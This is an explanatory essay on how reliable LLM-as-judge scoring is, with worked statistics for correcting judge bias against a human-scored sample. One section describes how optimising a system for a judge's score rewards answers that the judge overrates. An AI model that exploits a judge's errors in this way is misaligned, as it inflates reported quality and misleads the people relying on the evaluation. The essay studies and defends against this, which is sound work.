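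Choosing judges from different developers may not be enough to make their errors independent. On a related set of health questions, each of the three most similar pairs of judges came from two different developers. Extra training made the judges use more of the scale, but very little of the change in their scores was towards the human scores. Human-scored examples in the prompt helped one model more than training alone did, though its correlation with human scores was only 0.184.

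Raters can share mistakes too, and the study can't show whether the raters' common view or the judges' is more accurate. The judges may have detected some hallucinations that all three raters missed. An evaluator can find out by having an expert check a sample of the answers on which the judges agree with one another but not with the raters.

### Where the rubric is silent

Close agreement among model judges can also hide a gap in the rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 model judges scored the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. All had the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading model judges.

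Alpha was 0.75 for both groups on the ten answers to two of the questions. The difference came from the other question, mainly from three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Under the rules, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good", but the rules don't specify which label applies when that citation is missing. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

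None of the 26 judges reproduced the stricter reading. Twenty-two had average scores in or near the majority's range, three averaged between the majority and the strict examiner, and one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came fairly close to the strict examiner with an average of 2.33. The three leading judges all mentioned the missing citation in their explanations. They gave mostly 5.5 or 6, which is closer to a compromise than to either reading.

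This is a small study, and only one examiner held the minority view, on three answers. That examiner may have been applying a defensible reading of the rules or may have been unusually harsh. Still, the examiners' disagreement exposed a question that the rules don't settle. An evaluator who saw only the judges' alpha of 0.77 would have thought the rubric was fine.

Picking the judge that agrees best with the examiners would make this worse, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out, because a judge with the strict reading would agree less with a panel that mostly rejects it. Human panels can miss the same problem. If the evaluator had hired only the two lenient examiners, the issue would never have come up. The rules should be amended, because adding more human or model scorers can't settle how much a missing citation should lower the score. For the benefits chatbot, the equivalent might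 be an answer that gives the right deadline but doesn't name the form.

### Scales, layout and wording

A judge's scores can also depend on details unrelated to quality. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The scales allowed fractions, so the longer ones weren't more precise. Overall, models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, though the best scale varied by task.

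The models' own scores also changed with the rating scale. After conversion to a common range, the scores stayed consistent on tasks such as detecting toxic text, but much less so on the general quality of open-ended answers. A judge's 7 out of 10 therefore isn't necessarily equivalent to its 3.5 out of 5.

Scores averaged over all six models or all 12 people looked highly reliable on every scale. But the models agreed much less on open-ended quality, which the pooled figure did not show. Pooling tasks with very different typical scores increases the variance between outputs, which raises the intraclass correlation even if the scorers agree no better within any task. Evaluators should therefore report reliability for each task and use the same scale for raters and judges.

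RAND built its Judge Reliability Harness to find such problems before an evaluator relies on a judge. The software makes altered copies of a set of scored outputs. Some changes should reverse the verdict, such as rewriting an answer to break the rubric. Others should make no difference, such as paraphrasing the answer, adding blank lines or making it longer without changing the content. The harness also repeats identical requests and creates new answers for each level of a scale. A person can review the altered copies before the judge scores them.

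Dev and colleagues tried it with four judges on four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. On three of the four, the lowest average results came from changes in layout, not from paraphrasing. Judges also did worse when they scored essays from 1 to 6 than when they gave yes/no verdicts about harmful content. In the worst paraphrasing result, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected essay score only 40% of the time. (A score that is one point off counts as a failure here, so the essay test is stricter.)

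The results are preliminary because most tests used ten outputs, so a single output changes the result by 10 percentage points. In a test of whether judges noticed violations inserted into transcripts of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68.75% and three other judges scored 87.5%, a difference of three transcripts out of 16. An evaluator would need many more transcripts to choose between judges.

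Extra blank lines are unlikely to change a careful person's score, although the experts in GDPval considered style and appearance when they compared finished documents. An evaluator using a model judge can convert every output to the same plain layout before scoring, unless layout is one of the criteria.

### Optimising for the judge's score

All these errors become more serious when a developer uses the judge's score to improve a system, either by training a model to raise the score or by generating many drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour answers that the judge overrates as well as good ones.

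Suppose a judge's score is the true quality of the answer plus an independent error, with equal variance in each. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of many drafts, about half of that draft's apparent advantage over an average one will be error. The judge's agreement with raters on ordinary answers won't reveal this, because the selected drafts are not ordinary answers. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that a health service optimised in this way could drift towards what judges reward and away from what its community needs.

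Human ratings have the same weakness. A system trained on people's preferences can learn to sound friendly and confident instead of giving the deadline. The difference is mostly scale, since a developer can query a model judge millions of times.

The developer can check for this by scoring the final system with a different judge that played no part in the optimisation, which costs little to run. If the new judge's scores rise much less than the original judge's, some of the improvement probably isn't real. But if the two judges share an error, both scores will rise together, so the developer also needs people to score the optimised system's new answers.

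## Tying each score to quoted evidence

A score alone gives an auditor little to check. If a scorer says that a chatbot's answer states the application deadline, the auditor has to read the whole answer to find out whether it does. Evaluators can shorten that work by requiring human raters and model judges to quote the passage behind each score. This makes many wrong scores easier to catch, but there is much less evidence that it makes the initial scores more accurate.

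### Five steps for one answer

A quotation rule usually works like this:

1. Software splits the output into numbered units, such as sentences.
2. The scorer reads the output and decides whether it meets the criterion.
3. The scorer copies the words that justify the decision and gives the number of the unit.
4. Software checks that those words appear in that unit.
5. A person or another model checks that the words justify the score.

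Only the search for the words is mechanical. Everything else takes judgment, including the choice of what to quote.

Suppose the benefits chatbot gives this answer:

1. You qualify if your household earns less than $2,500 a month.
2. You can apply online or at your county office.
3. Last year, applications closed on 30 June.
4. Apply soon so that you don't miss out.

The criterion is "states this year's application deadline". The answer doesn't meet it, but a scorer could return any of these:

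| Score | Quoted span | In the text? | Justifies the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | "applications close on 31 July" | No | No |
| Pass | "applications closed on 30 June" (sentence 3) | Yes | No, this was last year's deadline |
| Pass | "Apply soon" (sentence 4) | Yes | No, it gives no date |
| Fail | None | Nothing to look up | Only if the scorer searched the whole answer |

Software catches only the invented quotation. The words quoted from sentence 3 are real, but the scorer has left out "Last year", so an auditor who sees only the quoted words could easily approve the pass. Auditors should see the whole sentence and preferably the sentences around it.

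Quoting the output also can't show that it is true. If the chatbot had written "This year, applications close on 31 July", a scorer could quote it exactly even if the real deadline was 30 June. The scorer needs the right date from the rubric or the official guidance. *WildTrace* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, normally gives its judges a rubric and the response but not the source text. When its researchers also showed the judges the relevant source passages, average scores hardly changed, but a few scores fell sharply because the responses contradicted the passages or contained invented details.

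### Checking that the quotation exists

A human rater can highlight words on a screen, which guarantees an exact copy, but a model judge has to reproduce the words it quotes and may change them. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary answers with citations, found that 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source exactly, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Most mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, but Mistral fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts.

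Ignoring differences in spacing or the style of quotation marks is harmless, but looser matching is risky. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are novel, compares a quotation with its source using this ratio:

similarity = 2 × matching words ÷ total words in both texts

One quotation checker accepts a quotation if its confidence score is above 0.6, which can let through errors that change the meaning. "Applications close on 30 June" and "applications close on 30 July" share four of their five words, so their similarity is 0.8, but anyone who relied on the wrong date could miss the deadline. Ellipses are also risky because "you … qualify" could come from "you do not qualify".

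The evaluator also has to decide what happens when the search fails. If OpenNovelty can't verify the quotation behind a finding that refutes a paper's novelty, it automatically withdraws the finding. A similar rule for the benefits chatbot would turn a pass into a fail whenever the judge misquoted a good answer. Since many mismatches are harmless, it would be fairer to ask the judge for the quotation again or have a person check it.

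Model judges are especially bad at locating text by character position. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had four models mark errors in translations, quote each one and give its start and end positions. For every model, at least 80% of the positions pointed to text other than the quotation. The researchers fixed this by searching for the quoted words and recording the first match. If a phrase appears twice, the first match may be the wrong one, so it helps to have the judge give a sentence number as well.

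### Checking that it supports the score

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (Xiong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a framework from educational testing that explains why a real quotation may not be enough to support a score. The framework separates a claim, the data behind it and a warrant, which is the rule that makes the data count as evidence for the claim. Here the claim is the score and the data are the quoted words. The warrant might be "a deadline is a date that applies to this year's applications". If the rubric doesn't include this rule, two scorers can quote sentence 3 and reach opposite verdicts, and both quotations will pass the software's check.

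How often a real quotation fails to support a claim depends on how strict the check is. In *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people checked 200 sets of questions, answers and quotations that a model had helped write and a filter had already screened. All the quotations matched their documents, and in 97% of the sets they supported the answer. In the rest, the quotation was usually related to the answer but didn't fully support it.

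*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested models on clinical claims, found a much bigger problem under a strict standard. Among claims with at least one exact quotation, the share with strict support ranged from 36% for GPT-4.1 mini to 79% for GPT-5 mini. Under a lenient standard, the share was 87% to almost 100%. Longer claims were generally less likely to have strict support. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share fell from 77% for claims under 25 words to 52% for claims of 35 words or more, probably because a longer claim makes more points that need support. This is another reason to write criteria that each cover one point.

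These support rates come from a model, which may be wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses fixed rules to find a cited passage and a model only to decide whether the passage supports the claim. Its judges still sometimes scored nearly word-for-word citations too low. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages from human-rights cases were sufficient grounds for an outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was no better than fair, and even that figure was unreliable because it came from only 30 documents. An evaluator who uses a model to check support should test it against people, like any other model judge.

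### Good reasons for a disputed score

People can also accept the evidence and reject the score. In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), three models scored 12 units of school science material from 0 to 3 on nine criteria and gave a reason with evidence for each score. Two experts then marked whether they agreed with each score and each reason.

| Judge | Average score | Scores accepted | Reasons accepted |
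|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| All three | 2.66 | 69.6% | 86.1% |

Most of the overall gap comes from Claude. The experts apparently thought it picked out the right things but scored them too harshly. All the units came from programmes already known for their quality, so the high figures for the other two judges are less impressive than they look. A judge that gave everything a 3 might have done nearly as well as Gemini.

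The experts also disagreed with each other about how to score the evidence. In one lesson, pupils build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because pupils predict, test and revise their designs. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts them to use scientific ideas such as force. Both descriptions could be accurate, and more quotations from the lesson wouldn't settle which score is right.

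An auditor who finds a judge's reason convincing may approve a score that doesn't follow from it. One precaution is to show the auditor the quotation, its context and the rubric, ask for a score, and only then reveal the judge's score.

### Evidence that something is missing

An omission, unlike a wrong deadline, can't be shown by a quotation, so the scorer can instead describe a search of the whole text. For the benefits answer, the entry might read: "I read sentences 1 to 4 for a date by which people must apply this year. The closest passage is sentence 3, which gives last year's date." This records what the scorer read, what would have counted and what came closest. A reader can refute the entry by quoting this year's deadline from the answer.

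Software can help by searching for dates and words such as "deadline", but a search without results doesn't prove an omission, because the deadline might be worded as "You have until the end of next month".

Another option is to quote the source that the answer should have reflected. Almaghout and colleagues let human raters mark words in the original text as well as in the translation, so a rater could point to a sentence that the translator had left out. Similarly, a rater assessing the chatbot could quote the deadline from the official guidance and state that the answer omits it.

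The record should also distinguish a missing item from a judgment about the whole text. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model judge links each rubric item to a numbered step in a mathematics solution, returning 0 if the item concerns the whole solution and −1 if no step is relevant. In translation, using the wrong variety of a language is a whole-text error. In one set that Almaghout and colleagues studied, about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. Human raters consistently gave these zero, as instructed, while the models gave them high scores because the meaning was accurate. Each sentence might look fine on its own, so a short quotation would be poor evidence of the error.

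Omissions are hard to spot for both people and models. Almaghout and colleagues compared the omissions that scorers marked in one set of translations. Pairs of human raters had an F1 of only 0.36, and the models' F1 with the raters ranged from 0.06 to 0.30. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and the models of the time were poor at listing the deletions. Newer models may do better, and a criterion that names the missing item gives the judge more help. But *AbsenceBench* tested only simple deletions and warns that subtler gaps, such as missing evidence or reasoning, could be harder to find.

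### How RULERS applies the rule

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a scoring procedure that combines quotations with a fixed rubric and human-scored examples. A model first turns a human-written rubric into a checklist. The checklist for school essays scored from 1 to 6 has 20 items under four traits, such as organisation, along with descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence.

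The software uses the same checklist file for every essay and stores it with a hash, a short code computed from the file's text, so any edit changes the code. This keeps the rubric constant but doesn't guarantee that it's right. When Hong and colleagues generated the 20-item checklist for summaries three times, the number of items that called for a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. An evaluator should review the checklist before locking it.

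The judge then reads the text as numbered sentences and paragraphs, and gives each item a 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). The evidence it must provide depends on the item:

| What the item covers | Required evidence |
|---|---|
| A specific claim, example or error | A quotation from one sentence |
| Coherence or the development of an argument | A passage from a paragraph, with a supporting quotation |
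| Tone or overall flow | A short diagnosis of the whole text, with supporting passages |
| Qualities that a short quotation can't fully justify | Lower confidence or a flag for human review |

None of these is designed for omissions. The software checks that quotations appear word for word where the judge says they do, and converts the item scores into a score for each trait:

trait score = lowest score + (points given ÷ maximum points) × (highest score − lowest score)

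If a judge scores a trait's five items 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the trait gets 6 of 10 points. On a scale from 1 to 6, the trait score is 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4. The software rounds the result to a whole number.

Finally, RULERS uses 200 human-scored texts to adjust for a judge that is too harsh or too lenient. A regression combines the trait scores with other information, including the judge's confidence and text length. Another adjustment makes the spread of scores resemble that of the human scores.

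Hong and colleagues trace one essay through the whole process. In the essay, a pupil urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a programme that sent people overseas to help after the Second World War. The judge gave trait scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, which average 3.5, and the adjustment produced a final score of 4, which matched the human score. All eight pieces of evidence passed the software's check. Yet for the item on whether the reasons come in a coherent order, the judge quoted only a sentence saying there were "a few different reasons" to join, which doesn't show what order they come in.

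The final score can't be traced fully to quotations, because it depends partly on the essay's length and on how people scored 200 other essays. An auditor can check the evidence for each item but also needs the regression to see why the total is 4 and not 3.

### What the quotations add to accuracy

With GPT-4o as the judge, RULERS reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.712 with human scores on the essays, compared with 0.443 when GPT-4o only read the rubric and gave a score. On three of the four datasets, RULERS also beat all four rival methods with each of the four judges, though sometimes by a very small margin.

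Summaries were the exception. RULERS had the highest kappa with GPT-4o, but it was only 0.415. With both Llama judges, a simpler checklist without verified quotations did better, with 0.259 against 0.206 for the small model and 0.461 against 0.445 for the large one. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Hong and colleagues suggest that some models may be worse at carrying out the structured procedure on this task.

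The main comparison favours RULERS because it was adjusted using the 200 human scores and the rival methods weren't. Hong and colleagues therefore applied the same adjustment to direct scoring, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. They also tested RULERS without the quotations and their checks. The table shows weighted kappa for each version.

| Method | Essays | Summaries | English learners' essays | Text written from data |
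|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.240 | 0.492 |
| Direct scoring, adjusted | 0.541 | 0.366 | 0.345 | 0.561 |
| RULERS without quotations | 0.683 | 0.374 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Full RULERS | 0.708 | 0.398 | 0.529 | 0.614 |

On the school essays, RULERS gained 0.249 over direct scoring. The step that matches the spread of human scores achieved a third of that gain on its own, and removing the quotations lowered performance by only 0.024. Across the four datasets, quotations added between 0.02 and 0.05. Removing either the locked checklist or the matching step lowered performance more than removing the quotations did on every dataset.

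All four differences favour quotations, but each is small compared with its margin of error, so the true effect on accuracy could be close to zero. The results on the summaries also offer little support for the more elaborate procedure in general. A rival checklist with the same adjustment scored 0.389, almost the same as full RULERS. With 100 human-scored examples instead of 200, adjusted direct scoring scored higher than full RULERS, at 0.374 against 0.339.

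Requiring quotations also takes more tokens. RULERS used about 4,800 per school essay, compared with 1,400 for direct scoring, although its long checklist accounts for some of the difference. The judges were 2024 models, and newer ones might use quotations better. On this evidence, the main reason to require quotations is that people can check them. An evaluator who only wants closer agreement with human scores would probably gain more from a fixed checklist and some human-scored examples.

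### Did the quotation lead to the score?

A scorer can pick a score and then look for words to defend it. He et al. told their judges to give the score first and then the reason. Asking for the quotation before the score seems better, and there is some evidence that it helps.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five small open-weight models pairs of summaries with essentially the same content, both written by the same language model. They labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older system, and asked for a verdict. They then swapped the labels, presenting the new ones as correct. The verdicts should have stayed the same because the summaries had not changed, but judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model.

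Tapwal and colleagues then tried locking the evidence. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone. With locked notes, judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Telling them to consider each criterion without locking any evidence barely helped, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

Some of the improvement might come from ties. Without labels, judges with locked notes called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie, while judges that gave a verdict straight away almost never did. But ties can't explain all of it, because judges that considered each criterion without locked notes also called most of the pairs ties when they saw no labels. The test is also somewhat artificial, since the two summaries differed in almost nothing but the label. Labels might matter less when one summary is clearly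 better. Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error and tested no large models.

Even a quotation written before the score may not have caused it, because the judge could have leaned towards a verdict before choosing what to quote. An evaluator can test this by deleting the quoted sentence and scoring the output again. If the benefits answer passes because of a sentence that gives this year's deadline, it should fail once that sentence is gone, unless the deadline also appears elsewhere. The evaluator can also give a new scorer only the quoted sentence and the criterion, to see whether that is enough for a pass.

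Whether a judge chooses the score or the quotation first may not matter much for a criterion that one sentence can settle. If the answer says "This year, applications close on 30 June", and that is the right date, the pass is correct however the judge reached it. The order matters more for a 3 out of 5 for clarity, because a scorer could probably find quotations in the same answer to defend a 2 or a 4. Human raters can rationalise too, so a scoring form could require them to highlight the evidence before entering a score.

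### When scorers choose different passages

Two scorers can agree on a verdict but cite different evidence. Xie and colleagues compared their model judge with human annotators on 664 rubric items for mathematics solutions. The judge and the annotators agreed on whether the solution satisfied the item 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.76). When both linked the item to a step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time. The judge's choice of step hardly changed when it repeated the task, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. Some items may relate to more than one step.

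Human raters disagree about locations much more often when they have to find the problems themselves. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method for evaluating translations, raters mark each error and give its type and severity. The score comes directly from the marked spans:

penalty = 5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × punctuation errors

A translation with one major error and two minor ones has a penalty of 7. This ties the score to the evidence more tightly than most rubrics do, but every missed or disputed span changes the score.

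*Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced ESA, a simpler method in which raters mark error spans and their severity but not the error type, and then give an overall score. It was 32% faster than MQM, and raters agreed more with one another and with their own earlier ratings. Scores calculated from the spans alone gave worse results than the raters' overall scores. Marking errors seems to help people judge a translation, but not to capture everything they consider.

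Almaghout and colleagues measured how well the marked spans matched under both methods, on different sets of translations. The table shows F1 scores.

| Measure | Two human raters | A model and a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| MQM, spans that overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| MQM, shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 |
| ESA, spans that overlap at all | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| ESA, shared characters | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |

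About half of the spans that one person marked had no match in the other person's work, even when one shared character counted as a match. Models did worse, although three of the four ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low. According to Almaghout and colleagues, an earlier comparison, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), also found that people agreed more with each other than with models.

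Raters partly disagree because they mark different amounts of text for the same problem. *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems* (2018) found that people often agreed on the type of error but not on its exact extent, even with instructions to mark as few words as possible. They also miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled translators mark the same texts as an earlier group of ESA raters. The translators' marks covered 90% of the errors that the earlier raters had found, while the earlier raters' marks covered only 21% of the translators'. (People who mark more text will naturally cover more of anyone else's, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.)

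Rubric scoring should be easier than this, because with a criterion such as "states this year's application deadline", the scorer knows what to look for. Two scorers may still copy different words, but comparing the sentence numbers they cite avoids disputes over where a quotation should begin and end.

If the sentence numbers differ, the evaluator can show each scorer the other's quotation and ask whether it would justify the score. A scorer who accepts it probably overlooked that passage or chose another that was just as good. A scorer who rejects it may be reading the criterion differently, and the evaluator may need to amend the rubric. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) uses a similar method, in which raters revise an earlier set of marks, either their own or someone else's.

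## Combining a human sample with model-judge scores

An evaluator with 2,000 chatbot answers can have a model judge score them all, but can often afford human scores for only a few hundred. The judge's pass rate is precise but may be badly wrong. The raters' pass rate is less likely to be badly biased, but it is imprecise because the sample is small. If the sample is random, the evaluator can use it to estimate the judge's average error and correct the judge's pass rate. This method is called prediction-powered inference.

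### Correcting the judge's average

Suppose the judge passes 80% of the 2,000 answers. The evaluator draws 200 of them at random, and raters give each one a final pass or fail.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pass | 136 | 8 | 144 |
| Raters fail | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

On these answers the judge passes 81% and the raters pass 72%, so the judge is 9 points too generous. Subtracting 9 points from 80% gives a corrected pass rate of 71%. The same calculation can be written with a weight, w:

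estimate = raters' pass rate on the sample + w × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate on the sample)

With a weight of 1, this is 72% + (80% − 81%) = 71%. The part in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the full set. The judge passed slightly more of the sample than of the full set, so the sample was probably slightly better than the full set, and the adjustment lowers the estimate by one percentage point.

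The method depends on random sampling. If every answer has the same chance of selection, the judge's pass rate on the sample will equal its pass rate on the full set on average over repeated draws. The bracket then averages zero, and the estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this holds for any weight that doesn't depend on the human scores. The result doesn't hold if the evaluator gives the raters the first 200 answers or the 200 shortest.

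### Choosing the weight

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 applies the adjustment in full. With a poor judge, full adjustment can be less precise than the human scores alone, which is why Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced an adjustable weight. The variance of the estimate is:

variance = Vh ÷ n + w² × Vj × (1/n + 1/N) − 2w × C ÷ n

n is the number of human-scored answers (200), and N is the number of judged answers (2,000). Vh and Vj are the variances of the raters' and the judge's scores, and C is their covariance, which measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. For yes/no scores, the variance is the pass rate times the fail rate, so Vh is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 and Vj is 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.1539. The covariance is the share of answers that both the raters and the judge pass, minus the product of their pass rates, or 0.68 − 0.72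 × 0.81 = 0.0968.

Vh ÷ n is the variance from human scores alone. The judge's scores add some noise (the term with w²) and remove some (the term with C). The best balance is:

best w = C ÷ (Vj × (1 + n/N)) = 0.0968 ÷ (0.1539 × 1.1) ≈ 0.57

| Weight | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raters only) | 72.0% | 0.032 | 200 |
| 0.57 | 71.4% | 0.027 | 276 |
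| 1 | 71.0% | 0.030 | 227 |

The last column is the number of human scores that would give the same precision without a judge. At the best weight, the judge's 2,000 scores add about as much precision as 76 extra human scores would. The 95% confidence interval narrows only from 66–78% to 66–77%.

These formulas treat the 200 answers as separate from the 2,000. Here the 200 are part of the 2,000, which raises the best weight to about 0.63 but leaves the standard error at about 0.027.

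The evaluator should also state which set of answers the interval refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy on all similar items. The figures above are for all similar answers the chatbot might give. The standard error for the pass rate on these 2,000 answers alone is smaller, about 0.025, because the raters have already scored a tenth of them.

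### How many human scores a judge can save

Judge scores are cheap, so the evaluator might hope to make up for a small human sample with millions of them. But the gain has a ceiling:

largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the raters' scores and the judge's. In the example, ρ² is 0.0968² ÷ (0.2016 × 0.1539), or about 0.30, so the largest gain is 1.43. However many answers the judge scores, the 200 human scores can't be worth more than about 287. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes/no scores and a random human sample, no other unbiased method that works only from the two sets of scores can beat this.

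Their main result is a limit for strong systems. If the judge agrees with the human scores at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective size of the human sample.

Counting the judge's mistakes helps explain why. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the raters on 90 of the 100. The judge then makes ten mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. At best, it fails all ten bad answers and also ten good ones, so half of its fails are wrong and the largest possible gain is 1.8. If it instead misses five bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, the largest possible gain is about 1.25.

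The same judge therefore becomes less useful as the chatbot improves. This table assumes a judge that is right 95% of the time on both good and bad answers.

| Chatbot's pass rate | ρ² | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 72% | 0.77 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 98% | 0.25 | 1.3 |

Dorner and colleagues' condition applies to the last two rows, where the chatbot is at least as accurate as the judge.

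The condition is most plausible when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The limit may not apply to a good judge if the rubric supplies the facts to check, such as the deadline. In the 2,000-answer example, the limit of 2 doesn't apply because the judge agrees with the raters on 83% of answers and the chatbot passes on only 72%. The gain is still only 1.43 because the judge's scores correlate weakly with the raters'.

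Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible gain on two real benchmarks. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below 2. On MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped, but the gain was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5, a stronger model. The limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it scores, and both judges and scored models have improved a lot since 2024.

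Percent agreement is a poor guide to these savings because chance can inflate it. A judge that passes a random 90% of answers agrees 82% of the time with raters who also pass 90%, but its scores save no human work. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using ρ² instead. His rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The judge in the earlier example, with a ρ² of 0.30, falls between these thresholds.

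### Reporting the result with an interval

Without the correction, an evaluator could report that the chatbot passes 80% of the time, with a 95% interval of 78–82%. That narrow interval accounts only for chance in which answers were sampled, not for the judge's 9-point bias.

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), Gao, Sicilia and Shi compared translation systems on six datasets. Every translation already had a human score, so they could hide most of the scores and check their estimates against the full set. Intervals from one model judge's raw scores contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time, instead of 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the correction also accounted for a judge bias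 of about 13 points and gave intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from human scores alone.

Uncorrected scores can also produce false differences between systems. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) compared search engines using GPT-4's labels and human labels. Of the pairs of engines that didn't differ significantly under the human labels, 36% to 72% did under GPT-4's labels, depending on the dataset and the measure, even with equal numbers of search topics. The human labels may have missed real differences in some of these pairs, but probably not in most of them.

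High agreement doesn't remove this risk. In Arawjo's simulations with numerical scores, false findings from raw judge scores were often most common when agreement with humans was "almost perfect", probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

The corrected interval can also be too narrow if the human sample is small. Gao and colleagues found that the usual test, which assumes a normal distribution, could give too many false findings when there were few human scores, and that a permutation test was more reliable. Calculating the weight and the interval from the same human scores can also make the result look more certain than it is. Arawjo's software does not report a correction based on fewer than 15 human scores, though 15 is a bare minimum.

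An evaluator comparing two chatbots should have raters score both chatbots' answers to the same questions, then apply the correction to the score differences. Hard questions tend to lower both chatbots' scores, and taking the difference cancels much of that effect. In Gao and colleagues' data, using different questions for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

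A reader can check a corrected pass rate if the evaluator publishes the two-by-two table for the human sample, the sampling method, the judge's pass rate on the full set, the weight and the interval. Publishing these does not settle whether the corrected figure should count as part of the validated record.

### When the outputs or the judge change

The correction applies only to the set of outputs the evaluator sampled from and the judge that scored them. Suppose the developer improves the chatbot, and raters would now pass 85% of its answers. If the judge's error rates on good and bad answers stay the same, it will pass about 87%. This is only about 2 points too high, because there are fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. An evaluator who reuses the old 9-point correction would report 78%, which is 7 points too low.

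*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, that can handle this change. The estimator relies on two rates from the human sample. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 136 ÷ 144 = 0.944. Specificity is the share of bad answers that the judge fails, here 30 ÷ 56 = 0.536.

estimate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

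For the improved chatbot, this gives the correct 85%. For the original one, it gives (0.80 + 0.536 − 1) ÷ 0.480, or about 70%.

This correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.480 roughly doubles any error in the numerator, and the standard error for the original chatbot is about 0.05, compared with 0.032 from the raters alone. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers. For all seven judges they tested, human scores alone would have given a lower variance than the correction. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to give a lower variance than human scores alone. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than this correction, so it is the better choice when the evaluator has a fresh random sample.

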